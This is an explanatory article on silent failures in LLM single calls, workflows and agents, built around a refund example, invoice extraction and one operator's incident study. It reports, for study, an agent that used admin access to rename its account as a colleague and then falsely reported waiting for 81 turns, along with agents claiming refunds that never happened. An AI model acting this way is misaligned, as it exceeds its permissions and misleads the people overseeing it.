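# How single model calls, workflows and agents fail, and how an agent can succeed at the wrong task

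## Single calls, workflows and agents, and how each signals failure

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. Developers use LLMs in three main ways. They can send one request and use the response, build the model into a longer program whose steps they fix in advance, or connect it to other software and let it decide what to do next. The third arrangement is usually called an agent. Companies now run agents that answer customers, write code and change records in live databases. All three arrangements fail, but they differ in how people find out. Some failures stop the program with an error message, while others produce a result that looks normal.

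A small job is enough to compare single calls, workflows and agents. An online shop sells a customer a pair of boots for $80, but a checkout fault causes it to charge the card twice. The customer also bought a jacket for $60 that week, and the shop correctly charged for it once. The customer writes to ask for a refund of the double charge. The shop wants to refund one $80 payment and leave everything else alone.

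The simplest build is a *single call*, in which a program sends a model one request and gets one response. The shop's program puts the email and a list of recent charges into the request, the model drafts a decision ("refund the second $80 charge"), and an employee reads the draft and makes the refund by hand.

A *workflow* joins several model calls and tools in an order that a programmer has written into the code in advance. Here the first model call classifies the email as a refund request. The code then looks up the customer's charges, and a second model call identifies the duplicate. The code checks that this charge matches another one in amount and order number, issues the refund, and has the model write a reply.

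An *agent* is a model that chooses its own next action, sees the result, and decides when to stop. The shop gives it tools for listing charges, issuing refunds and sending email. To make a *tool call*, the model writes the name of a tool and the details that tool needs, such as a charge number and an amount. The surrounding program, called the harness, runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and writes either another call or a closing message.

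The distinction between workflows and agents comes from *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic. In a workflow, models and tools follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent, models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The guide advises developers to start with the simplest design that works, and adds that a well-prepared single call is enough for many applications. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the definition in a blog post of the same name, because most people who say "agent" assume that everyone shares their meaning. The distinction is still not perfectly sharp, since the guide counts as a workflow the "orchestrator-workers" pattern, in which one model splits a job into subtasks that no programmer listed. Such a system has fixed code around a part that behaves much like an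 agent, and it can fail in the ways that workflows do and in the ways that agents do.

### Which failures raise an error

An *error signal* marks a step as failed in a way a machine can act on. Common kinds are an exception (which interrupts a program when it cannot carry out an instruction), an error code from another service, and a timeout, when no reply comes within the allowed time.

| Design | Who chooses the next step | What can go wrong with the refund | Error signals | Who sees the result before it takes effect |
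|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | Nobody; there is only one step | The draft names the wrong charge or misstates the shop's rules | Timeout or error code from the model's provider; a reply in the wrong format | The employee who reads the draft |
| Workflow | The programmer, in advance | A wrong output feeds the next step; an unusual case fits no path | The same at each model call, plus payment-system errors and failed checks between steps | The code's own checks; a person only if the programmer added an approval step |
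| Agent | The model, during the run | The agent picks the wrong record or tool, repeats itself, stops early or exceeds the task | Tool errors, which go back to the model; limits on steps or cost | Nobody, unless the designer makes the agent pause for approval |

The employee in the first row is part of this shop's setup, and other single calls may not have one. If the shop sends the draft straight to the payment system, a wrong draft leads to a wrong refund without anyone checking it first.

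The workflow's programmer knows where in the run the model will name a charge, and can put a test immediately after that step. Anthropic's guide calls such a test a "gate". In the refund workflow, the gate would reject the jacket charge because the customer has only one $60 charge. A programmer could build the same test into the agent's refund tool, but the agent may also have good reasons to refund a charge with no duplicate, such as a return, a lost parcel or a price promise. The test would have to allow for all of these.

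With agents, it also matters who receives the signal. A tool error normally goes back to the model, which may retry, try another route or give up. Models are fairly good at noticing errors that are reported explicitly. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools of agents built on six models, including timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. The agents responded as if there was a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, compared with 26.8% of trials with no planted fault.

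A *silent failure* is one that produces no error signal, or whose signal reaches nobody who can act on it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) deals with the first kind. One program requests a number from another and gets a well-formed reply with a success status code, but the number is wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant system in daily use, deals with the second kind, a failure "whose error signal never reaches a human in actionable form". More sensors would help with the first kind, but the second requires someone to fix the route from the sensor to a person.

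### The arithmetic of many steps

A workflow or an agent takes more steps than a single call, and each step is another chance to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the usual calculation gives a run of *N* steps a *p*^*N* probability of success. At 95% per step, a two-step run succeeds about 90% of the time, a ten-step run about 60%, and a twenty-step run about 36%. For a twenty-step run to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

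*GraphFlow* (2026), which describes a system for building workflows, applies the formula to the measured success rate of calls from clinical workflows to outside services, which was 97.08%. At that rate, a workflow with five such calls would finish about 86% of the time, and one with ten about 74%.

The multiplication is valid only if a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another, and real steps are seldom that independent. Suppose all twenty steps depend on one server that is up for 95% of runs, and nothing else makes them fail. Each step still succeeds 95% of the time, but the failures all fall in the same runs, so the whole job also succeeds 95% of the time. *GraphFlow* mentions shared outages like this, along with retries and human fallback, which rescue steps that would otherwise have made the run fail. Results may also be worse than the multiplication predicts.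 *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, suggests that long runs go wrong faster than a constant failure rate per step would imply, because most agents have little ability to detect and undo an early mistake. The 36% is best taken as a baseline. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) measured success far above the product of the single-step rates, though partly because of how it graded long tasks.

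For an agent, even *N* is uncertain. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty, so errors can lengthen a run as well as result from its length.

*Less Is More* (2026) compared chatbot designs for static analysis, the examination of program code without running it. With the model Qwen 72B, which is much weaker than today's best, a tool-using agent returned the right result 25.0% of the time. A design that left less to the model did so 58.3% of the time, and the agent never solved a task that this simpler design could not. The paper notes that the agent took 4.8 steps on average, and that 90% accuracy per step would give a success rate of roughly 59%. It calls this consistent with the gap, but says that no experiment isolated compounding errors as the cause. The caution is right, because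 some per-step accuracy will always fit a single end-to-end success rate. The paper's description of the failures, none of which has to raise an exception, is more informative. The agent drew wrong conclusions from large, half-relevant search results, kept gathering context without converging on an answer, or garbled a correct intermediate result in its final reply.

### Three questions about a finished run

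Suppose the refund agent reads the customer's email, lists the three charges, and calls the refund tool with the number of the jacket charge. The payment system confirms that the charge exists, that the shop has not already refunded it, and that the amount does not exceed the original payment. It sends $60 back to the card and returns a success code. The agent writes to the customer, "I have refunded $60 to your card," and stops.

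The software ran at every step, and the records changed as the agent reported, with a $60 refund in the database. Software can also run without error when the agent's report is false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund that the database had no record of. Here the report was true, but this was not the change that the shop and the customer wanted. The customer is still $20 out of pocket, the double charge for the boots still stands, and the shop's books show a jacket that nobody has paid for.

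Error signals help answer only the first of these questions. The payment system holds charges, amounts and refund limits but not the customer's email, so in that system a mistaken request to refund the jacket is identical to a proper one for a returned jacket. A better error code would not help, because the payment system processed the request correctly. Such a refund is a *wrong-but-successful action*, meaning that the software carries it out correctly but the task did not call for it or the rules forbid it.

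Wang and colleagues make the third question more exact. They describe a task by the outcome it should reach, the conditions that must stay true throughout (invariants), the actions the agent may take, and a budget. A run *completes* the task if the outcome holds at the end. It completes the task *in compliance with policy* only if every action was also authorised and the invariants held. For the refund, the outcome is that one $80 payment for the boots goes back, and an invariant is that no other charge changes. An agent that refunded the jacket as well as the spare boots payment would complete the task but break the invariant, so a test that checked only the outcome would pass it.

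They also discuss a run from a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Renaming accounts was not part of the task, but an administrator can do it.

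### Traces, state checks and judges

Answering the second or third question requires looking beyond error signals, for example at the *trace*. This is the record of one run, with its messages, tool calls and their results, and some papers call it a "trajectory". A crashed program leaves a stack trace, a list of the functions it was executing. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide, warns that this is too little for an agent, because a developer also needs to see what led the model to its decision. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of systems made up of several agents. In 72% of them, the trace contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 31% an agent or a tool flagged a deviation. Human labels already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those the model placed the start of the error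 within one step of that mark. People had not yet repeated the annotation under the same protocol, so the exact shares are provisional. The trace of the jacket refund also contains evidence that contradicts the error, because it includes the list with two identical $80 charges.

A *state check* compares the records left after a run with the records the task required. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing that Anthropic published in January 2026, gives the example of an agent that tells a user "Your flight has been booked". A state check looks for the reservation in the database. That settles the second question, but it settles the third only if somebody has specified the required records in enough detail. The guide's illustrative test for a refund agent requires a resolved ticket, a processed refund of no more than $100, a verified identity and a confirmation to the customer.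 An agent that verified the customer, refunded the jacket and closed the ticket would pass. The check would catch the mistake only if it specified which charge to refund. A tester can easily do that for an invented customer, but in the live shop nobody has worked out the right answer to an email that arrived a minute ago, because that is the agent's job. State checks can also fail an agent that served the user well. The guide reports that the model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected answer did.

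An *LLM judge* is a language model that a developer asks to decide from a trace whether a run succeeded. It needs no answer key, so it can also work on live cases. But it has to interpret correctly the same email and list of charges that the agent misread, and its verdict depends heavily on what the developer asks. The judge in the guide's sample test is asked whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the shop's policy. A polite, clear message about the wrong $60 could meet all three criteria. The guide recommends comparing judges closely with human experts and letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

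## A single call that returns a valid but wrong answer

Developers who use a single call usually ask for the response in a fixed format so that a program can read it. The most common format is JSON, a plain-text notation for named values. A *schema* lists the fields the response must contain and the type of each, such as text or number.

Many failures of a single call are easy to catch. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) made 210 calls to six models, each with a PDF and a schema. They got no usable JSON in 103 cases, all of which a few lines of code can detect. The response was empty in 41 cases, had a stray comma that JSON forbids in 31, and broke off partway in 9. In the other 22, the provider's service rejected the document as too long.

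A refusal is just as easy to detect if the developer defines a marker for it in advance. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to turn pizza orders into structured records and to return a fixed string for anything else. When one model wrote its records in the dataset's own bracketed notation, 85.8% of its responses to genuine orders were correct, 10.3% were silently wrong, 0.6% were unparseable and 3.3% were refusals. When it wrote them in plain words, the shares were 87.5%, 4.5%, 4.6% and 3.4%. Accuracy differed by less than two points, but the plain-word version made fewer than half as many silent errors, partly because more of its failures were unparseable and therefore visible. Both models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters, so the exact shares are weak evidence about large models.

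Developers can also prevent malformed output with *constrained decoding*. A model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that this raised the share of valid output from five small models from between 78.6% and 92.9% to 100%. Constrained decoding improves the content much less. In a test of tool calls in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and their correctness did not change.

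Trying to enforce valid structure can also make results worse. When Ferguson and colleagues switched to the providers' own constrained modes, valid output fell from 51% to 37%, partly because the services rejected some schemas outright. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) found in *LLMStructBench* that prompting methods that secured valid structure from weaker models also increased the number of wrong values. This may be because a model that cannot make sense of a message now returns a well-formed guess instead of something unusable.

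### An invoice with the wrong total

Suppose the online shop from the refund example uses a single call to read its suppliers' invoices. One invoice lists four shelving units at $200 each and two packing tables at $220 each. Below them are a subtotal of $1,240.00, sales tax of $99.20 and an amount due of $1,339.20. The schema has fields for the line items, the tax and the total. The model returns the correct line items and tax, but puts the subtotal, 1240.00, in the total field.

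| Check | What the program tests | Result for 1240.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The response parses and has every field | Passes |
| Type | The total is a number | Passes |
| Range | The total is between $1 and $10,000 | Passes |
| Presence | The figure appears somewhere on the invoice | Passes |
| Sum of line items | $800 + $440 equals the total | Passes |
| Sum with tax | $800 + $440 + $99.20 equals the total | Fails |
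| Label | The figure stands beside "Amount due" | Fails |

A check that only adds up the line items would accept the wrong total, because their sum is the subtotal. Adding the tax exposes the error, but only if the model read the tax correctly. If it had also returned a tax of zero, the extracted figures would have been consistent with each other despite not matching the invoice. Checking how the invoice labels the extracted total would still catch the error, although suppliers word that label in different ways. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a checking system for businesses that combines arithmetic and label checks.

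A stricter schema would not help. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) points out that JSON Schema, the standard language for schemas, cannot express rules that compare one field with another, so constrained decoding cannot enforce them. The developer has to check the sum in separate code that runs after the response arrives.

This kind of mistake is common enough that *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses confusing "Subtotal" with "Total Amount" as an example of one of its error types for scanned receipts. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a different benchmark with the same name, explain that a dense document repeats amounts and dates in the same format, so a plausible value can end up in the wrong field. Arithmetic checks catch only some of these errors. In *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), a commercial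 extraction tool got 94% of fields right and passed 93% of consistency checks, such as whether net amount, tax and rounding add up to the gross amount. The wrong fields did not necessarily cause the failed checks, because a wrong supplier name does not affect any sum.

### How often valid output is wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) scored each response's format and values separately. Each test record has a source text, a question, a schema and a correct answer that people wrote with some help from a language model. The records come from 5,000 sets of Wikipedia passages, 209 PDF documents and 115 recorded meetings. All 21 models received the documents and meetings as text, so the scores don't depend on how well a model reads images or understands speech. The researchers turned off extended reasoning, or set it as low as the model allowed.

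The benchmark's *JSON pass rate* is the share of responses that parse and fit the schema. Its *value accuracy* is the share of expected values that the response matches exactly. Across the models, value accuracy was 15 to 25 points lower than the pass rate. On the Wikipedia questions, GPT-5.4 had a pass rate of 99.9% and a value accuracy of 82.5%, and it got every value right in 48.6% of records. The best value accuracy was 83.0% on those questions, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target market as ages 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35". In tests with three models on the meetings, constrained decoding changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

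A response that fails the format check scores zero on both measures, so the whole gap comes from responses that passed it. But not all of these errors are harmful. The scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American", and it penalises correct list items that are in a different order. On the Wikipedia questions, a response whose fields overlap too little with the expected ones gets no credit for any of its values. The benchmark's makers also rank their own model in it. Their later leaderboard, Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, shows a similar gap for newer models. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scores 99.3% for format and 78.7% for values. The leaderboard does not include the GPT-6 generation.

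Answers read from bank cheques leave less room for paraphrase. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five commercial systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could extract the payee, amount, date and bank from 750 synthetic cheques. The systems never returned invalid JSON, but they got all four fields right on only 14.8% to 45.4% of the cheques. Most errors were in the date, because the systems tended to return every date-like string on the cheque. An open model that the researchers trained on about 3,000 sample cheques got all four fields right 88.9% of the time, so the task was not beyond current methods.

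A model can also go wrong after reading everything correctly. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models 48 complete records and asked them only to rearrange the records into a nested structure, for example by school and class. On one layout, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% of them in the right place. A check that each value appears in the source would miss this, because a student listed under the wrong class still has the right name and grade. The larger Gemma 4 31B placed 99.9% correctly on that layout, though on another it got only half the test cases entirely right. Three smaller models made no mistakes on new test cases when the researchers both sorted the input into the order of the output and had the models write each record as a separate entry with its full path.

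Extraction has improved quickly, and many systems now exceed 95% on the main measures of older benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore built *ExtractBench Pro*, a set of 100 harder documents. The best system, the coding agent Claude Code with the model Opus 5.5, extracted 61 of them without an error. The test covered agents and specialised services rather than single calls. The researchers also adjusted the documents until few or no pilot systems got them entirely right, so the result is a poor guide to accuracy on an ordinary invoice.

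### Valid code that computes the wrong thing

When a single call returns code, a format check can establish only that the code runs and produces output of the right shape. In *Plausible but Wrong*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source research system of several cooperating agents, on 18 astrophysics tasks. Fourteen of these require code that runs CAMB, a program that calculates patterns in the radiation left over from the early universe. They ran each task ten times in each of three setups. A run scored zero if it produced no output file of the right shape. Otherwise, its score was the accuracy of the input parameters multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting curve.

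| Setup | Runs with output of the right shape | Mean score | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call to GPT-4o-mini | 9% | About 0 | No valid output, in about 91% of runs |
| CMBAgent one-shot mode, without CAMB's documentation | 62% | 0.15 | Valid output but a wrong curve, in about 47% of runs |
| CMBAgent one-shot mode, with the documentation | 96% | 0.85 | Silent errors on two tasks |

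The paper's abstract contrasts 0.85 with a score of about 0 "without context", but the near-zero score came from the direct call. The abstract's sixfold improvement is relative to the 0.15 that one-shot mode scored without the documentation.

Despite its name, CMBAgent's one-shot mode is closer to an agent than to a single call. It skips the planning and review of the longer mode, but it allows up to 50 rounds of reasoning, and a helper agent can look up CAMB's documentation during the run. The only true single call in the study is the direct one to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and it mostly failed in a way that any program could detect. Silent errors became the main problem once the system could usually produce working code. Such a system can try to repair code that crashes, but it has no reason to continue after the code produces a plausible curve, even if the curve is wrong.

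Even with the documentation, two tasks scored below 0.1. In one, most runs left out a setting, which made the curve wrong by a factor of about 100,000. A range check written by someone who knew the expected size would have caught the error. In the other, the code correctly calculated a separate value for each angular scale but then averaged them into a single number. The documentation did not cover the units or the final processing that these tasks needed.

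CMBAgent's multi-step mode, Deep Research, divides a task into steps, assigns them to specialised agents and retries failed steps. Rawat and Flek ran it five times on each of four research problems, two of which asked for quantities that the data could not determine. One asked for the universe's expansion rate from supernova data, which cannot determine it without an independent measure of distance. A representative run reported 69.99 ± 0.34 km/s/Mpc with no warning. Rawat and Flek fault the agent for adding the expansion rate to the analysis, but the prompt in their appendix asks for it, so the agent's failure was leaving out the caveat. The other such problem asked for the mass of a galaxy's dark-matter halo. The five estimates ranged over nearly a factor of 1,000, and no run reported a problem. Comparing the runs would have exposed the error in the halo mass, but not the error in the expansion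 rate if every run made the same mistake.

The two remaining problems had enough data but required a long chain of analysis. In a study of how planets' sizes depend on their masses, the runs disagreed on key results, and none added a caveat. In a study of galaxies that bend light, four of the five runs produced neither usable output nor an explanation. The fifth gave a ratio of about 1.05 and did not mention that this differs from the published value of 1.019 ± 0.008. There were too few runs to estimate how often such failures happen.

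### When nobody reads the output

Like the draft refund, a wrong total does no harm until somebody acts on it, so an employee can check it first. An employee who has the invoice open beside the extracted fields can find the amount due in seconds. An employee who sees only the fields is unlikely to notice the error, because 1240.00 looks as reasonable as 1339.20.

If the shop's program sends the total straight to the bank, that protection is gone and the supplier receives $99.20 too little. At 1,000 invoices a month, with 1% of totals wrong, the program would make ten wrong payments a month without an error message. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the silent error rate matters more than accuracy here, because a more accurate format can still result in more wrong orders. In a workflow, the next step would treat the wrong total as correct, much as an agent may accept a wrong value from a tool.

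The shop can keep most of the protection without reading every invoice. Its program could pay automatically only when the sum with tax and the label both match, and send everything else to an employee. Some correct invoices would also go to the employee. The pizza models had a similarly strict rule, to refuse anything that was not purely an order, and they refused between 2.1% and 10.1% of genuine orders. Polite wording made this worse because the training data contained none. One version refused 6.1% of orders that included a greeting, "please" or "thanks", compared with 2.6% of the rest.

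## A workflow that reported its own errors as industry news

When a single call returns a wrong value, an employee may read it and spot the error, but in a workflow the value often goes to another model, which can turn almost any input into fluent text. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, documented several cases of this in a June 2026 study of a personal assistant that Wu designed and runs.

The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which collect material, summarise it with language models and send the result to the user. Code sets the order of each job's steps, so the jobs are workflows. The system also includes an agent that answers messages and can use tools, for example to write files. Wu protected the system with 4,286 unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the system still follows Wu's own rules.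 Wu still recorded 22 incidents of silent failure in eight weeks, and the tests and checks kept passing during most of them.

### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

One job runs every night and looks for connections among about 290 notes. A script first has a model pick out noteworthy points, which Wu calls signals. A later model call receives the collected signals and writes a digest for the user. One night the job failed as follows:

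1. Some text from the web contained a malformed character, half of a two-part code that is valid only as a pair.
2. The program that was writing the request to the model raised an exception at that character and stopped, so the request went out incomplete.
3. The adapter, which passes requests on to the model's provider, rejected the request with error code 400, the standard web code for a bad request.
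4. The script's logging function printed "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" on standard output, the channel on which a command-line program delivers its results. The calling script saved everything on that channel as signals.
5. The later model call received these error messages with an instruction to find connections between fields. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models), and the system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

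The writing program raised an exception and the adapter returned an error code. But once the script had saved the error messages as signals, the next step could not distinguish them from the notes' contents. Wu thinks the model wrote about a platform in trouble because that is the story most likely to contain so many error codes. This is plausible, though Wu did not test it.

Command-line programs have a second channel, standard error, for diagnostic messages. The calling script did not capture that channel, so Wu added `>&2` to the logging line to send its output there. Wu also made the job clean up malformed characters, gave it a rule for encoding errors and warned the model in its prompt against treating error text as news, but credits the redirection with stopping the failure from spreading. The redirection alone would not have recovered the lost request, but it would have left a gap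 where the signals should be, which a program can easily detect.

### Fail-plausible output and gray failure

Wu calls this kind of failure *fail-plausible*. The system turns an internal error into fluent, believable output and delivers it to the user. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, has since adopted the term.

Another case began when the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert and told the user to change a disk-access setting. Weeks later, that setting proved relevant to a real fault elsewhere in the system. Wu still counts the reply as a fabrication because the model had no grounds for it at the time.

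Systems other than Wu's also give confident answers based on faulty input. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) planted faults in the tools of four agents. Between 6% and 26% of the runs ended in a confident wrong answer, depending on the model.

The idea descends from *gray failure*, which Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, defined from incidents in Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Fault-tolerant systems often assume that a component either works or stops. Many components instead degrade in ways that their monitors miss. A server may keep sending its "heartbeat", a regular message that it is running, while the part that handles requests is stuck. In Azure, some virtual machines had severe network problems while their monitor reported them as healthy. Their heartbeats travelled through the host computer and never used the faulty connection,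 so no recovery began until a customer complained. Huang and colleagues define gray failure by this disagreement between the monitor and at least one user of the system:

| | User sees no problem | User sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor sees no problem | No failure | Gray failure |
| Monitor sees a problem | Early warning | Ordinary failure, such as a crash; repair begins |

Fail-plausible output doesn't fit this table well. A user who believes the story about Hugging Face notices no problem, and the monitor detects none, so the incident falls in the "no failure" cell. It becomes a gray failure only when the user starts to doubt the digest. The older definition depends on users noticing bad service, but a model can write a faulty digest that looks fine.

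Huang and colleagues also show that backup components can make gray failures worse. Suppose a data centre has *n* central switches, and each request fans out to *m* servers through switches chosen at random. The probability that a request uses one particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With four switches and twenty servers, it is 99.7%. The network routes around a switch that crashes, but one that silently drops some of its traffic may affect nearly every request. Each additional switch could also develop this fault.

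A backup also caused one of Wu's fail-plausible incidents. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, the backup filtered lines from the source material by a mechanical rule. This left headings arranged like a review, and the job's status file wrongly recorded that a model had written them. The output passed casual inspection for weeks, although no model had made anything up.

### Five classes of silent failure

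Wu sorted the 22 incidents by mechanism into five classes.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment or platform | A watchdog, a program that monitors other programs, died because of a platform quirk. It stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored the watchdog. |
| Mistaken design assumptions | A program identified the parts of a model's reply by line number. When the model left out a line, users received messages with a separator string as the title. |
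| Swallowed or diluted errors | An evening digest failed on two consecutive days with the message "502: Bad Gateway". A free quota had run out, but three programs in turn had dropped parts of the explanation. |
| Chained fabrication (fail-plausible) | A model saw a list of papers relevant to the user's project and announced that the project had released a new version. The version number existed only in an internal change log. |
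| Omitted operations and blind diagnostics | A finished and tested job never ran, because nobody had added it to the computer's schedule. |

The classes overlap, and Wu also discusses the watchdog's week-long absence under the last one, which is the largest with eight incidents. Chained fabrication has four. Most of the incidents therefore resemble ordinary software failures, and many could have happened in a workflow without a model.

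The checks could fail silently too. In 67 governance checks, the test code was in a field that the checking program did not read, so for months the program ran an empty piece of code for each check and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this through *sabotage validation*, deliberately breaking what a check is supposed to protect to see whether the check fails. One new check still passed after the sabotage, and investigating it led to the other 67.

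### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Nearly every incident had the same three layers. A *trigger* starts the failure, an *amplifier* is the design flaw that lets it spread, and a *concealer* is the gap that keeps people from noticing it. In the Hugging Face incident, the trigger was the malformed character and the amplifier was capturing log messages as data. One plausible concealer is that nothing between the two model calls tested whether the signals came from the notes.

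Wu argues that a repair should address the amplifier or the concealer rather than the trigger. Web pages will always contain some malformed text, so removing one bad character leaves the job open to the next. Amplifiers and concealers are limited in number, and the designer controls them. According to Wu, every failure that came back during the study had been repaired only at its trigger. For example, Wu fixed a script that used a code library without importing it. Two days later, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight scripts. Each script raised an error, but a guard let the jobs continue by skipping the affected code, and all the tests passed.

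After that, Wu wrote the lessons down as general rules and turned many of them into scanners, programs that search the whole code base for violations. By the end of the study, none of the mistakes covered by a scanner had recurred, though many of the scanners had existed for only a few weeks.

### The file that silenced the assistant

Another incident began when the agent, after handling an alert, saved a note that the task was complete in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as a scratch file, but the software reserves the name for a control file. When the file contains text, the software instructs the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement word if nothing needs attention. The gateway, which delivers the assistant's messages, removes that word to spare the user pointless notifications. For 13 hours the model answered every message from the user with that word and the gateway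 removed it, so the user received nothing.

The file system accepted a valid write, the model followed its instructions, and the gateway removed the word it was supposed to remove. Saving the note under that name succeeded, but it was the wrong action and made every later reply disappear.

Wu classifies the incident with the omitted operations, but it began differently from the failures of the scheduled jobs. The agent decided during the run to save a note and chose the file name HEARTBEAT.md itself; no programmer had written that step. A fixed job can also write to the wrong file, but the name usually appears in its code, where a reviewer or a scanner can compare it with the list of reserved names before the job runs. With an agent, the protection has to be in the tool that writes the file. Wu's system now intercepts attempts to write to reserved files and replaces the text with a harmless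 placeholder.

### How long the failures lasted and who noticed them

The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 60-day case, a backup to an external drive failed with a permission error. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log. By default, macOS denies scheduled programs full access to the disk. The same restriction had blocked the diagnostic tools. They returned empty output, just as they would have if they had found nothing, and the diagnosis procedure recorded this as normal.

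In Wu's account, how long a fault went unnoticed depended on how far it was from any test, and had little to do with how complicated the code was. Ordinary bugs showed up in a unit test or the next run, but faults in the installation, the operating system's permissions or the monitoring itself could last for weeks.

People noticed about 70% of the failures by reading the assistant's output as its user would, for example when a digest seemed shallow or the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Wu calls the figure approximate and warns that it may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

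Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have prevented any of them, although in two cases they would have given a partial early warning. In 12 cases, the checks did not cover that kind of problem at all. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would block the same kind of failure, at least in large part, in 13 of the 15 cases. Wu concludes that audits prevent known failures from recurring but do not predict new ones.

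The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fault that an existing check caught in advance would not have become a silent incident and so would not be in the sample. Wu makes this point about the unit tests, and it also applies to the audit. The 13 out of 15 is a judgement by the people who wrote the new checks. Wu and an AI collaborator, Anthropic's Claude, also classified and wrote up all the incidents, without independent annotators. The study covers one system on one operating system, and it omits failures that nobody had noticed by the end, so the longest silent failure may have lasted more than 60 days. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to other systems. The traced mechanisms are stronger evidence, because readers can check each chain of causes against the public incident reports and test suite.

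### Automating the attentive reader

If a person reading the output is the best detector, a program might do some of that reading. An October follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), describes such a program. It applies five fixed rules drawn from past incidents, one of which looks for error codes in text meant for the user. If a rule is triggered, an LLM judge examines the text and must support any problem it reports with exact quotations.

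On historical examples, the fixed rules caught all six known cases and flagged none of the four good texts. But they missed all four examples of new kinds of fabrication, including an invented conference acceptance. Such a claim contains no error code or suspicious phrase, so rules that check wording can't detect it. Of the 24 incidents Wu had labelled by then, 16 had produced no text for the user that the program could have checked.

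Wu set the rules for judging the live trial in advance. In 12 days with its alarms switched on, the program raised none. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, so with no alarms Wu reports it as undefined. A further 56 daily entries up to 5 October also contained no alarm. During that time, on 28 September, Wu discovered that two jobs had been saving empty notes for about five months. The jobs called the note-writing program with options it did not support. That program discarded the content, saved the name of the first option as the entire note, printed "recorded" and returned success. The 327 resulting notes had entered the search index, the weekly review and the nightly digest. They were outside the material the automated reader examined, and Wu found them only because a count that should have been positive was zero.

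The reader also failed silently ten times during the trial. In one case, it sampled only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document and, because the sample ended mid-word, reported that the document had been cut off. Wu uses the program for the daily search for known problems but still spends time each week reading the output.

### Are fixed steps more dependable?

The nightly job in Wu's study carried out its steps in the right order, but bad data still passed between them. Developers often assume that a workflow is more dependable than a model that chooses its own steps. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that loops, branches and sequences are correct only if something executes them exactly as specified, whereas a model picks each next step from a probability distribution. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) proposes that personal assistants reuse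 carefully engineered workflows instead of improvising each task. Wu's study cannot show which approach is more dependable, because nobody ran the same jobs with an agent in charge.

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. The researchers drew up flowcharts for booking a trip, solving problems with the video-call program Zoom, and handling an insurance claim. In one design, the popular framework LangGraph controlled the conversation. It gave the model instructions for the current step only, and at each branching point it made an extra model call to choose the next step. In the other design, the model had the whole flowchart in its standing instructions and kept track of its own position. The program still called the model at every turn, so this design is closer to an agent without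 tools than to a single call.

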